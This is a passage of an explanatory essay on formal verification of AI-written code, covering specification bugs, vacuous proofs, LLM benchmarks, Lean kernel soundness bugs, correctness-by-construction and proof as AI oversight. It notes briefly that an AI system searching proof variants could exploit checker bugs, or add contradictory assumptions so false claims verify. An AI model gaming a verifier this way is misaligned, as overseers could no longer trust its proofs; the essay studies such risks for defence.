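Experts have made the same mistakes in large verified systems. IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, carried out each client request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When Pedro Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, the system still verified. Silva and colleagues also cite a later tool, IronSpec, which found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. A specification can also be wrong rather than incomplete. Symbolic Software, one party to the dispute with Cryspen, says it found three bugs in the verified code of a cryptographic library, two of them in the mathematical specification.

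### Assumptions that can never hold

If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from tests of systems that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean. The researchers introduced an error into each correct step and checked whether the translation of the altered step could be proved anyway.

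One step assumed that 3^x = 5, and the altered version replaced the original's 45 with 51. Kimina, a model trained for such translations, declared x a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. When Kimina translated the correct version, it declared x a real number, for which the assumption can hold.

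Cornish and colleagues ran eight systems on the benchmark, which contains 12,784 steps. The four systems specially trained in translation all turned many false steps into provable statements, and the ones that handled correct steps best did this most often. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it significantly less often. A contradictory precondition in a program, such as "N ≥ 0 and N < 0", would likewise make false claims provable, and Dafny could then verify a square root function that always returns 7.

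The property "every request eventually receives an answer" is true of a system in which nobody can make a request. Model checkers have had tests for passes of this kind since 2001, according to the short history in *Bounded Loops* (2026), and commercial tools now routinely look for them. Silva and colleagues test Dafny proofs by adding the line `assert false` at the end. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions are contradictory.

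*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar check for Lean that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the old proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics, prompted this check. Somebody had compared a translation back into ordinary language with the original and judged it faithful, but two of the assumptions about the zeros contradicted each other.

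These checks can reveal a contradiction but can't rule one out, because the solver may fail to find it. For a precondition, a more conclusive test is to produce one input that satisfies it. For example, N = 10 shows that the precondition N ≥ 0 is not contradictory.

A theorem can also depend on assumptions that don't appear in its statement. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, which later proofs can use without proof, and the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem relies on. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes running this command on a bogus proof of that theorem, which the company had built by exploiting a fault in Lean. The list contained Lean's three standard axioms and one more, added by a feature called `native_decide`. This feature accepts the result of running compiled code, so the proof is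 sound only if the compiler is correct. The extra axiom doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but it shows the reader an assumption to check.

Locking the specification before a model starts work, as Bursuc and colleagues did, stops the model from deleting a requirement or adding a convenient assumption, but it doesn't strengthen a specification that was already weak.

### What a 99% acceptance rate counts

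A verifier may accept nearly every program because the programs give it little to prove. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) showed this by reproducing a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. In that method, a language model answers a request for Python code by writing a Dafny program, which Dafny checks and then compiles to Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three problem sets.

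| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs whose postcondition refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Share of all generated programs that passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

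Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny proved some properties, such as termination, but nothing about whether the result was right.

The model was copying the example in its prompt, which listed a few expected results instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes these results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The acceptance rate on LiveCodeBench was therefore a poor measure of correctness, since Dafny accepted 92.2% of programs but only 55.2% passed the tests.

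The row about separate specifications is easier to misread because it counts only postconditions that use a definition from a second file, where this kind of pipeline is supposed to keep the specification. It leaves out useful postconditions written directly into the program, such as `r == 2*x`, but includes references to definitions that are always true. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference doesn't make a proof vacuous, so the drop from 99.1% to 1.9% overstates the problem. The share of programs with no postcondition is better evidence.

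Verified code generation can fail in three ways. The verifier may reject the program. It may accept a program whose proof has no link to the specification. Or the proof may be linked to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user asked for.

To measure this last kind, Vempaty and colleagues used their system, VCG, which discards any component whose contract doesn't refer to the specification. Of 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of Rust problems, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or in the tests, would produce the same failures.

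The other 1,316 programs in the harder set had a proof and passed the tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the programs' specifications, partly by running each postcondition on correct and wrong outputs. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed every check. All 1,316 seemed to work, but for most of them the proof didn't establish that the program met the full requirement.

### Models that don't match the code

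Engineers usually verify a simplified model of a distributed system rather than every line of its code. They often write the model in TLA+, which describes a system as variables and the actions that change them. The TLC model checker can then explore the states the model can reach. The result applies to the real system only if the model behaves like the code.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write faithful TLA+ models of systems. It supplies the source code of eleven systems, from a simple operating-system lock to the leader election procedure in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. It checks whether each TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs in TLC, conforms to the code, and satisfies a list of invariants that the system should have.

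To measure conformance, the researchers record real runs of the system and split them into steps, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards. TLC then checks whether the same action in the model can lead from the first state to the second.

In a later round, newer language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, according to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*. In one case the researchers had asked Claude for a model of etcd, a distributed database that uses the Raft protocol. Claude produced a model very similar to the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper, with little that was specific to etcd.

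Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper contained two mistakes. First, it kept a server's old vote when a new one arrived, as many textbook examples do, so a later count could include two votes from one server. In the real code, the new vote overwrites the old one. Second, the model ignored any message from a newer round of the election than the receiving server's own. A real server moves to the newer round and then processes the message.

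Including states in a model that the real system never reaches usually produces false alarms, which somebody will investigate, but leaving out real states can hide bugs, because TLC never examines those states. ZooKeeper servers catch up with a newer round in every election, so this model left out a routine part of the system's behaviour.

A model may fail a conformance check because it combines several steps of the code into one, which can be a sensible simplification, so a score of 46% doesn't mean that 54% of the model is wrong. The score covers only what happened in the recorded runs. In one test of a lock, no recording included a particular way of acquiring it, so the test couldn't show whether that part of the model was correct.

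Even a faithful model is useful only if the properties checked against it matter. People write TLA+ models to find subtle failures, such as those that arise only when several processes interleave. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* observes that language models tend to state obvious properties and miss the subtle ones that would reveal these failures.

One remedy is to translate the code mechanically instead of asking a language model to describe it. Cheng and colleagues tried a partly mechanical version: a language model translated each statement, and the system assembled the results by analysing the program's control flow. For the simple lock, all four language models reached full conformance with this method, while three of them had scored 80% without it. For etcd, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a model good enough to test, and its conformance rose from 7.7% to 15.4%.

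Those language models date from 2025. The benchmark team has since developed its translation tool, Specula, into a full agent, and SIGOPS reports that the agent now gets full marks for conformance and invariants on every current task. The team is grading its own agent on its own benchmark, but the result suggests that a model with access to the code and the tools can do much better than 46%.

Differential testing is another remedy. It runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. Anthropic and its collaborators used it for FlashProve, a prototype that lets a customer check which language model produced a reply. The provider's computer attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply, and the customer runs a verifier on it. (This kind of proof is a block of data about one computation, not a proof that a program is correct.)

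FlashProve has two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but a theorem guarantees that it accepts only valid claims. The other is written in C++ for daily use and has no such theorem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the two agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct, but as Dijkstra pointed out, testing can reveal bugs and cannot show that there are none.

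The developers also admit that the paper describing the protocol, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match. Comparing the two verifiers can't reveal a mistake that both contain because the paper was misread. Somebody has to read the Lean statements, and Anthropic provides an interactive tool to help.

### A buffer overflow under a verified program

The Lean version of zlib, lean-zip, avoids this problem because the Lean program that the theorem describes is also the program that runs. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author set another agent to attack lean-zip.

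The main theorem about lean-zip, that decompression undoes compression, holds for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte. It doesn't cover decompressing a damaged or malicious file that the compressor did not produce. There are also no theorems about the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives.

The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent, running Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105.8 million executions, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in the application code, which is impressive because programs of this kind written in C have had many. It found two bugs outside it.

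One flaw was in the archive reader. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, a layer of C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap round to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. This is the same kind of error as the overflow in the C version of the square root. The bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

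No theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the runtime bug. Lean's logic treats a list of bytes as a mathematical object that takes up no memory, and the proofs assume that the runtime implements this object correctly. A theorem about the archive reader might still have protected lean-zip, because a malicious file reached the runtime bug through the same unchecked size, but the bug would have remained for other Lean programs.

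The post compares this with a 2011 experiment in which researchers tested compilers with randomly generated C programs. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, but did find some in its unverified front end.

A proof about the compiled binary, like the one for libsignal, would also cover the runtime code. It takes less work to fuzz verified programs anyway, as the author did, with most of the effort on the parts that the theorems don't cover.

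### A false proof that passed two checkers

The runtime bug left the theorem true, but the running program did not behave as the theorem described. A bug in the proof checker is worse because the theorem itself may be false. In the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to have two such bugs.

Patrick Hulin found one of these flaws with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel make the kernel accept any statement, including "false". Lean (2026) fixed the flaw on 22 July and pointed out that such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. Anyone who checked untrusted proofs with comparator, as recommended, was safe.

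Ramana Kumar found the other bug, and comparator did not stop it. The kernel skipped a check on certain data types that contain themselves inside another type, as a tree might contain a list of smaller trees. Kumar used this to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture, unproved since the 1930s, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd.) Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the disproof (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Lean (2026) released a fix on 28 July.

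Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a separate bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the developers had fixed a week before Kumar's bug came to light. The disproof's false step was in a place that Lean's kernel never examined, and the old version of nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the language model involved had seen the report about nanoda.

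Using several kernels still helps, because getting the disproof past both took two unrelated bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. But the kernels need to be designed independently. A third one, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Lean now hosts a public site where anyone can submit a kernel and compare its results with the others. Lean's later release notes recommend using an external checker as well as comparator, since comparator alone misses some kernel bugs.

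Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit this kind of bug by accident, and Kumar's exploit took deliberate work. But an AI system that tries thousands of variants of a proof and keeps whatever the checker accepts could find such a bug without being asked to.

### Which gaps depend on when the proof is made

As with the request to remove duplicates, a weak postcondition does more damage when a program is constructed from it than when a finished program is checked against it. IronFleet's programmers filtered out repeated requests even though their specification didn't require it. A derivation from the weak sorting postcondition, however, could end with the single assignment `output := []`.

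Constructing a program from its specification doesn't expose a contradictory precondition either. Every side condition in the derivation assumes the precondition, so if the precondition can never hold, all the side conditions are true and the rules allow any code. The remedies also work with either approach. One can look for an input that satisfies the precondition before any code exists. Altering a program does require a program, but any correct one will do.

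The gap between model and code depends much more on which came first. If the code came first, someone must describe it in the language of the proof, and that description can be wrong in the ways that SysMoBench measures. If the program is written in that language from the start, as lean-zip was, or generated from the verified model, there is no separate description to get wrong. This advantage lasts only while people run the verified version. FlashProve's Lean verifier was too slow for daily use, so its developers wrote another in C++, which might not agree with the Lean version.

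Proving a finished program and constructing one from stated intent rely on largely the same trusted base. A derivation checked in Lean depends on the same kernel and runtime as a Lean proof about an existing program, so a bug in the kernel or runtime affects both. The compiler is an exception, because a proof about the binary doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. But that part of the proof has to come last, since the binary doesn't exist until the program is finished.

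## What is gained and lost by moving the proof earlier

A derivation and a proof about a finished program rely on nearly the same trusted base, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much work each takes and how soon each exposes a mistake. Advocates of construction claim that the programmer knows the invariants from having built the program around them, that an error shows up in a single step, that the code takes a form that is easy to prove, and that fewer wrong programs get written along the way. But construction requires someone to settle the requirements before anything runs, work within a restricted set of steps, and reopen the derivation when the specification changes. It also doesn't apply to software that already exists. Most of the advocates' claims are older than language models, and the one about wrong programs is the easiest to quantify.

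### How many wrong attempts early checking avoids

Suppose a program takes 10 steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.8. All 10 are right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. If the model writes whole programs and starts over whenever one fails, it needs 1/0.107 ≈ 9.3 programs on average, or about 93 steps. If a checker tests each step as soon as the model writes it, the model repeats only the wrong steps. Each step then takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the model writes an average of 12.5 steps in total.

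If a program has n steps and each is correct with probability p, completing it requires generating an average of n/pⁿ steps when only the finished program is checked, and n/p when each step is checked before the next is written. The gap widens quickly with length. At p = 0.8, a 20-step program takes about 1,735 steps with the first method and 25 with the second, and a 50-step program takes about 3.5 million against 62.5. A better model narrows the gap. At p = 0.99, a 10-step program takes 11.1 steps against 10.1, although a 100-step program still takes 273 against 101.

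Graham-Lengrand hopes that checking at every token would let much smaller models do the work. The arithmetic supports this in principle, since a model that gets only half its steps right would need 20 steps with immediate checks, while the better model needs 93 without them.

But the figure of 93 assumes that the model learns nothing from a failure except that there was one. Verifiers usually point to a place in the program. Suppose the message always identifies the first wrong step:

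| How the checking works | Steps written, on average | Checks run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program; start over after a failure | 93 | 9.3 |
| Whole program; rewrite everything from the first wrong step | 23.75 | 3.5 |
| Whole program; replace only the first wrong step | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Each step as soon as it exists | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If error messages are perfect and repairs are local, checking at the end takes no more writing than checking at every step. It also takes fewer runs of the checker, though each run covers the whole program. So most of the advantage of early checking in this example comes from showing where the error is, which perfect error messages would also do.

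The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If the model instead has a 0.8 chance of getting the whole problem right and otherwise gets it wrong throughout, then whole programs succeed 80% of the time and also take 12.5 steps on average. If there is one step it never gets right, neither method works. In the KIT study of single refinement steps, Claude solved most tasks either every time or never, which looks much more like a mixture of easy and impossible tasks than a steady 0.8 chance of success.

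A derivation can also reach a dead end, for example by strengthening the square root's postcondition to r² = N. If each accepted step had a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, and the model noticed only at the end and started over, about 60% of derivations would succeed and the average number of steps needed to finish would rise from 12.5 to about 21.

Finally, checking a partial program requires a condition to check it against. In the square root derivation, a person chose that condition, "r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ N". A model that must invent such conditions has more chances to make a mistake. The checker is less of an obstacle, because ordinary verifiers can already check partial programs. *Traits for Correct-by-Construction Programming* represents a hole as a call to a method that has a contract but no body yet, and a post-hoc verifier can prove the calling code by assuming that the missing body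 will satisfy the contract.

### Ten students and two short programs

The experiments that directly compare the two approaches have tested people. Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, had ten students write and verify two programs of under ten lines. One finds the position of the largest element in an array, and the other divides one integer by another without the division operator, much like Hoare's example. Each student wrote one program in CorC, a graphical editor for the refinement rules, and the other in ordinary Java, which they then verified with KeY. CorC uses KeY to check its side conditions, so the two tools can prove roughly the same things.

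The students came from a course on software quality that had taught them both tools, and most had worked as programmers. The researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions, allowed 30 minutes per program, and examined all 347 versions of the code on which students ran the verifier.

| Final program | Java and KeY | CorC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 8 | 4 |
| Minor defects | 1 | 3 |
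| Major defects | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 2 |
| Verified (included in "correct code") | 2 | 3 |

Students wrote correct code twice as often in plain Java as in CorC, but verified one fewer program in Java. With ten programs per tool, either difference could be due to chance. The students also knew Java far better than CorC's editor, which Runge and colleagues think explains the two incomplete programs.

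In the saved Java versions, six of the ten programs were already correct when the student first ran KeY, but none of the six verified at the first attempt because the invariant was wrong or too weak. When a program searches for the largest element, the invariant has to state that the current candidate is at least as large as every element examined so far, and students often failed to specify which elements those were. Many then changed correct code. One student made as many as ten changes to a correct program. The program stayed correct after each change but never got an adequate invariant. Several students kept switching between searching the array forwards and backwards.

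Dijkstra predicted this trouble for people who leave the proof until last, but the students who used CorC had much the same trouble. Only three of their ten programs had sound invariants and intermediate conditions, compared with two in Java. Many of these students refined the entire program before they first ran the verifier, so they used a construction tool mostly to check finished programs. The study is therefore a weak test of starting from the invariant. Ralph-Johan Back's group has programmers write the invariants before any code, and it found that even then people arrive at a good invariant by repairing incomplete and partly wrong ones.

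The claim that construction locates errors had more support in the students' questionnaire answers than in their code. Most students thought CorC was better for avoiding or fixing defects because it ties a failed proof to one statement, but five would use CorC for verification and four would use KeY. In the programs that were neither incomplete nor hopelessly wrong, students found 12 of 15 defects (80%) in CorC and 3 of 4 (75%) in Java.

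A failed step shows where the proof breaks down, but the cause may be elsewhere. One student using CorC forgot to decrease a loop counter, then noticed and correctly added the missing instruction. The proof still failed because the invariant was also wrong, so the student moved the instruction to a place where the program sometimes skipped it. Similarly, if the square root program's invariant omits r ≥ 0, the proof fails at the loop body even though the loop body is correct.

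The same group ran a second study online in 2021, bringing the total to 23 students. *Scaling Correctness-by-Construction* (Bordis, 2025) summarises both. Students again wrote correct programs that they couldn't verify in time, usually because of a weak invariant. Across the two studies, most students preferred CorC because its feedback was more detailed.

### Smaller proofs of the same code

Bordis also compared the tools without students, on 40 Java methods of up to 20 lines taken from bank account, email client and elevator programs. CorC proved all 40, while KeY on its own proved 34 automatically. KeY tended to fail on loops, which CorC splits into several smaller proofs.

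On the 34 methods that both could prove, neither was consistently faster. CorC was about 18% faster on the email client, 24% slower on the elevator and nearly the same on the bank account. In contrast, *Tool support for correctness-by-construction* (Runge et al., 2019) reported that CorC reduced verification time in an earlier, smaller test.

However, the 40 methods already existed in Java. Bordis imported them into CorC and added intermediate conditions, which KeY didn't receive. So the result is better evidence for dividing a proof into small parts than for writing it early. Someone with finished code can also divide the proof, by putting assertions between the lines.

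Writing those intermediate conditions takes work, which Bordis measured on two families of related programs, a list of integers and another bank account. The specifications for construction contained 162% more conditions for the list and 130% more for the bank account, not counting loop invariants, which were the same for both approaches. Bordis judged most of the extra conditions to be simple. With them, KeY needed 53% to 82% fewer proof steps on the five methods compared. This trade-off is doubtful for a human programmer, because it takes more of the programmer's time to save the computer's. It looks better if a language model can write the conditions and the solver rejects the bad ones.

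### What construction demands in advance

A derivation can't start without a postcondition, and the program can't run until somebody has filled its holes. Dijkstra answered that an incomplete specification can still be exact about the part it covers. That helps when the user knows which part is missing. But someone who asked for duplicates to be removed may realize they wanted [1, 2, 3] only when they see [1, 3], and for that they need a program, or at least an example of its output.

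Bordis adds a testing stage to CorC between specifying a program and verifying it. The tool generates test cases from the specification, runs them, and reports any input that fails, so the programmer can fix obvious mistakes before attempting a proof. Because the tests come from the formal specification, they won't reveal errors in the specification itself unless a person looks at the outputs.

The restrictions on how to write a program come partly from the tools. In CorC, the blocks that Runge and colleagues added to the classic rules can't contain a `return`. When Bordis imported the Java programs, CorC translated for-loops incorrectly, and the loops had to be adjusted by hand. The work on traits avoids most of these problems by basing construction on ordinary methods, which also lets programmers choose the size of each step. Ordinary code has another advantage for language models, because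 their training data probably contains far less refinement notation than Java or Python.

Changing the specification partway through is more serious. Runge and colleagues watched five experienced CorC users solve two small problems, and all five succeeded. Refining and checking went well when the specification was right from the start, but verification took drastically more effort when the specification needed adjusting.

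How much has to be redone depends on where the change falls. Suppose the user of the square root program decides after all to round to the nearest whole number. The old derivation can stay exactly as it is, with its postcondition r² ≤ N < (r+1)² now serving as an intermediate condition. One new step at the end is enough:

if N > r² + r then r := r+1

For N = 8, the old program gives r = 2. Since 8 > 6, the new step raises r to 3, the nearest whole number to the root. For N = 6, it leaves r at 2. By contrast, deciding to run the program on 32-bit integers affects all the arithmetic in the derivation.

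Runge (2023) explains in *Correctness-by-Construction for Correct and Secure Software Systems* that programmers can prove the steps independently and in any order, as long as the specification stays the same. When something changes, CorC identifies which steps need a new proof. Bordis extended this to calls between methods. If a programmer changes the contract of `update`, which alters the balance of a bank account, CorC marks the call to it inside `transfer` as unproved and does not change the unaffected steps.

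Post-hoc proofs can also need rework when the program changes, as the seL4 team found when it added one small feature to a verified kernel. An auto-active verifier recomputes its verification conditions automatically, but if the change breaks an invariant, somebody still has to find a new one.

### When code and proofs are cheap to redo

The case for early proof depended heavily on how much human work proofs required, and that premise has weakened the most. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proved the correctness of one transformation in CertiCoq, a compiler verified in Rocq. This is probably the same experiment that zoep described. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the proofs, but they seldom had to explain the reasoning. If a model can produce such a proof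 with little help, discarding a failed one no longer wastes much human work.

Gabriela Moreira draws a similar conclusion about code in TechRadar's *'Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more'*. She runs Quint, a company that makes a language for formal models of software, so she has a stake in the matter. She argues for catching design errors early because a person is far more likely to spot a problem in a design they can still reason about than in thousands of lines that an AI has written around it. She no longer thinks the older argument, that rewriting code after months of development is expensive and error-prone, is a strong one. Programmers sometimes noticed a forgotten case while typing the code themselves, and they lose that chance when a model writes it.

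This is a good argument for settling the design early, particularly for concurrent and distributed systems, which Moreira considers among the hardest to test. It doesn't show that anyone should prove each step as it is written, since vericoding also settles the specification early. A written plan also has little value by itself. Moreira worries about design processes that consist mostly of text files, because people can read the files but can't run them or interact with them in any other way.

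Some of Dijkstra's other premises don't depend on wages, such as his premise that cases multiply in a program without useful intermediate descriptions. Cheap attempts don't remove the exponential growth in the search calculation either. At a hundredth of a cent per step, the difference between 93 steps and 12.5 is less than a cent. But starting over after each error would cost about $350 for a 50-step program and about $49 million for a 100-step one. No sensible system would start over each time, but the figures show that low prices can't replace informative errors once programs get long.

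His remark that programmers have the reasons for each step in their heads is harder to apply. A model working in one long conversation still has access to the reasoning behind its code. A new assistant given the code without the conversation has to reconstruct that reasoning, as Yao found when assistants repeated one another's library searches.

No controlled experiment seems to have established whether language models do better when they prove each step as they write it. Such an experiment would give the same model the same specifications and budget, and vary only when the checks happen. The KIT study had no group that verified its code only after finishing it. *Vero* came closer by testing the same agents with and without the freedom to write the code themselves, with mixed results, but it did not make them check their code in small steps. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) observes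 that most earlier work on language models and verification fixed the code and asked only for a proof, which helps explain why this experiment is missing.

Researchers are now building systems that combine the two tasks. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* develops the code and the proof together. *P³* (2026) has the model plan the structure of both before it writes either, so that they fit together. A shared plan makes the model less likely to commit to code it can't prove. Unlike a refinement, though, a sensible plan can still contain a step that no checker has confirmed. Even if joint planning turned out to be clearly better, it would therefore remain unclear how often the checker should run.

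### Keeping a proof valid

A proof can stop working even if the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example from AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a verifiable form of the language Ada. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved a set of operations that move data safely between areas of memory. The code was still correct, but the proof failed in the latest prover, which used different search heuristics.

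Ochem knew that to fix this he would have to run the prover, find the failing checks, allow more time, and add or adjust assertions where that wasn't enough. He expected the work to take several days and had put it off for years. In 2026 he gave an AI agent the code and a blog post he had written about the original proof. With a few hints, the agent finished in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover. Ochem then asked the agent to make the proof less demanding, and it got the proof to pass at a lower effort setting, with a time limit of 120 seconds per check instead of 600.

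This is a vendor's account of one program, and the case was favourable because neither the code nor its specification had to change. The file also contained assertions explaining why the code was correct, so the agent didn't have to rediscover the argument. SPARK can also execute those assertions during testing, which gives some independent evidence that they are true. A new requirement would have been a harder test, since the agent might have needed to change the contract, and a person would then have had to review that change.

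To preserve the advantage of having worked in small steps, a team has to store the derivation or leave its intermediate conditions in the code as assertions. Runge and colleagues built a program that finds the largest element of a list. The final Java file contained the contract, the loop invariant and the decreasing quantity, but no longer the separate contracts of the blocks from which they had built the program. A maintainer who receives only that file is in nearly the same position as someone with a post-hoc proof.

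### New components beside old ones

Other programs already depended on the 123 libraries that Claude verified and on Signal's encryption code, so construction was not an option for them. A team adding a component to such software can still construct the new part and prove the existing code post hoc. *Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification* describes a range of efforts to combine the two approaches, aimed at faster delivery and reasonable cost as well as correctness.

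CorC supports this by converting a Java method into a form that a programmer can refine and prove, then writing the result back into the original file as Java. The rest of the project remains ordinary Java, which the team can test or verify in the usual way. Bordis estimates that converting the three existing programs by hand would have taken about a working day. If a method's post-hoc proof fails, a programmer can also import just that method and divide it into steps to find which one fails.

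Contracts connect the two parts. Suppose a programmer constructs `transfer`, which moves money between accounts by calling an old method, `update`, once for each account. The proof of `transfer` relies on the contract of `update`, which might state that the balance changes by exactly the amount given. CorC assumes that `update` meets this contract without checking it. If the old code silently rejects a withdrawal that exceeds the overdraft limit, `transfer` could pay money into one account without taking it from the other, even though every step of its derivation passed.

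A post-hoc proof of `update` would expose the false promise in its contract. The team could then correct the contract to cover refused withdrawals, and CorC would mark the call in `transfer` as unproved. The programmer would have to reopen that part of the derivation and decide what a transfer should do when the first account can't pay. Without a proof, the team could at least test `update` against its contract, starting with a withdrawal just over the limit.

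## Proof as a means of overseeing and training AI systems

A programmer who constructs `transfer` can rely on the contract of `update` without reading its code if someone has proved that the code meets the contract. This is also true if an AI system wrote `update`, so some researchers see proof as a way to oversee AI systems as well as to find bugs.

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* starts from the problem that AI systems generate material easily but auditing it is hard. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes a possible remedy in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes the formal specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and the person runs a small proof checker. For an integer square root program, the person would read little more than the specification, r² ≤ N < (r+1)², whether the system returned a three-line loop or 500 lines of bit manipulation.

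The argument assumes that the specification is shorter and clearer than the code and covers everything that matters. It also assumes that the checker rejects every invalid proof and that the code's author cannot change the specification.

### When a specification can stand in for the code

Specifications are often shorter than the code they describe, but not always. TensorLean's specification had about one line for every 15 lines of GPU code, while a one-line Python function that sorts every third element needed three conditions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a study of seL4's components in which the specification grew roughly in proportion to the code. If that holds generally, the specification for a codebase ten times as large would take about ten times as much review, even if it is shorter than the code.

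The length of the specification also depends on how far the reviewer trusts the author. A reviewer who expects a sensible program can leave most of its behaviour unstated, but one who doesn't has to rule out every unwelcome program. One line is enough for the square root, because only one r passes for each N. For most software, a specification that leaves the author no freedom could be as long as the program. Distrust is the reason for asking for a proof, but as it grows, reading the specification instead of the program tends to save less work.

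Short specifications can also exclude things people need. Max von Hippel, a co-founder of the software company Benchify, disputes the claim that specification is easy if one "carves reality at the right points". The example given for that claim was a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs. Von Hippel replied that the proposed specification would forbid all web access, because any web access can have side effects. AI companies would never use such a sandbox, since they want to train models to browse the web.

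The remaining premises are more a matter of engineering. The two kernel bugs of 2026 showed that a checker can't be assumed to be sound. But in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Leonardo de Moura says that Lean now has two verified checkers and will soon have a third. A proof about a checker can rule out mistakes such as a skipped check, provided that Lean's rules are stated correctly. A script can stop the author from editing the specification, but it is harder to stop the author from filling in something the specification deliberately left open. The verification company Theorem ran into this problem when it tried to generate specifications automatically.

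### One specification generator for 1,276 translations

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, describes a translation of *Logical Foundations*, an interactive textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. The company didn't write a specification for each of the book's 1,276 statements. It wrote one program, rocq-dove, that generates them all. Each translation goes through five steps:

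1. rocq-dove reads the Rocq original and generates a theorem saying that the translation is equivalent to it.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean version.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same system.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the two are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions.

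The definition of "equivalent" relies on isomorphic data types. Two data types A and B are isomorphic if there are functions *to*, from A to B, and *from*, from B to A, that undo each other. A value a then matches b if *to*(a) = b. A translated addition is correct if adding two numbers and converting the result gives the same answer as converting the numbers and then adding them.

Isomorphism alone is too weak a test for theorems. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so any two true statements are isomorphic, and "true" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler were correct. rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. The grader must also reject translations that introduce a contradiction. If the original assumes that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, an agent could define the reals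 as an empty set, keep the assumptions, and use the resulting contradiction to prove any equivalence.

The agents translated 1,237 statements (97%) without human help. The other 39 were six very hard statements and 33 that those six blocked. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the remaining 33. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. Agents that tried to translate a statement along with more than nine of its dependencies never succeeded, so the system gave them the finished translations of earlier statements and had them translate only the new one. Longer statements were still harder to translate. Judging by the computing time needed, Theorem Labs rated 93% of the shortest statements easy, but none of those with 20 or more new lines.

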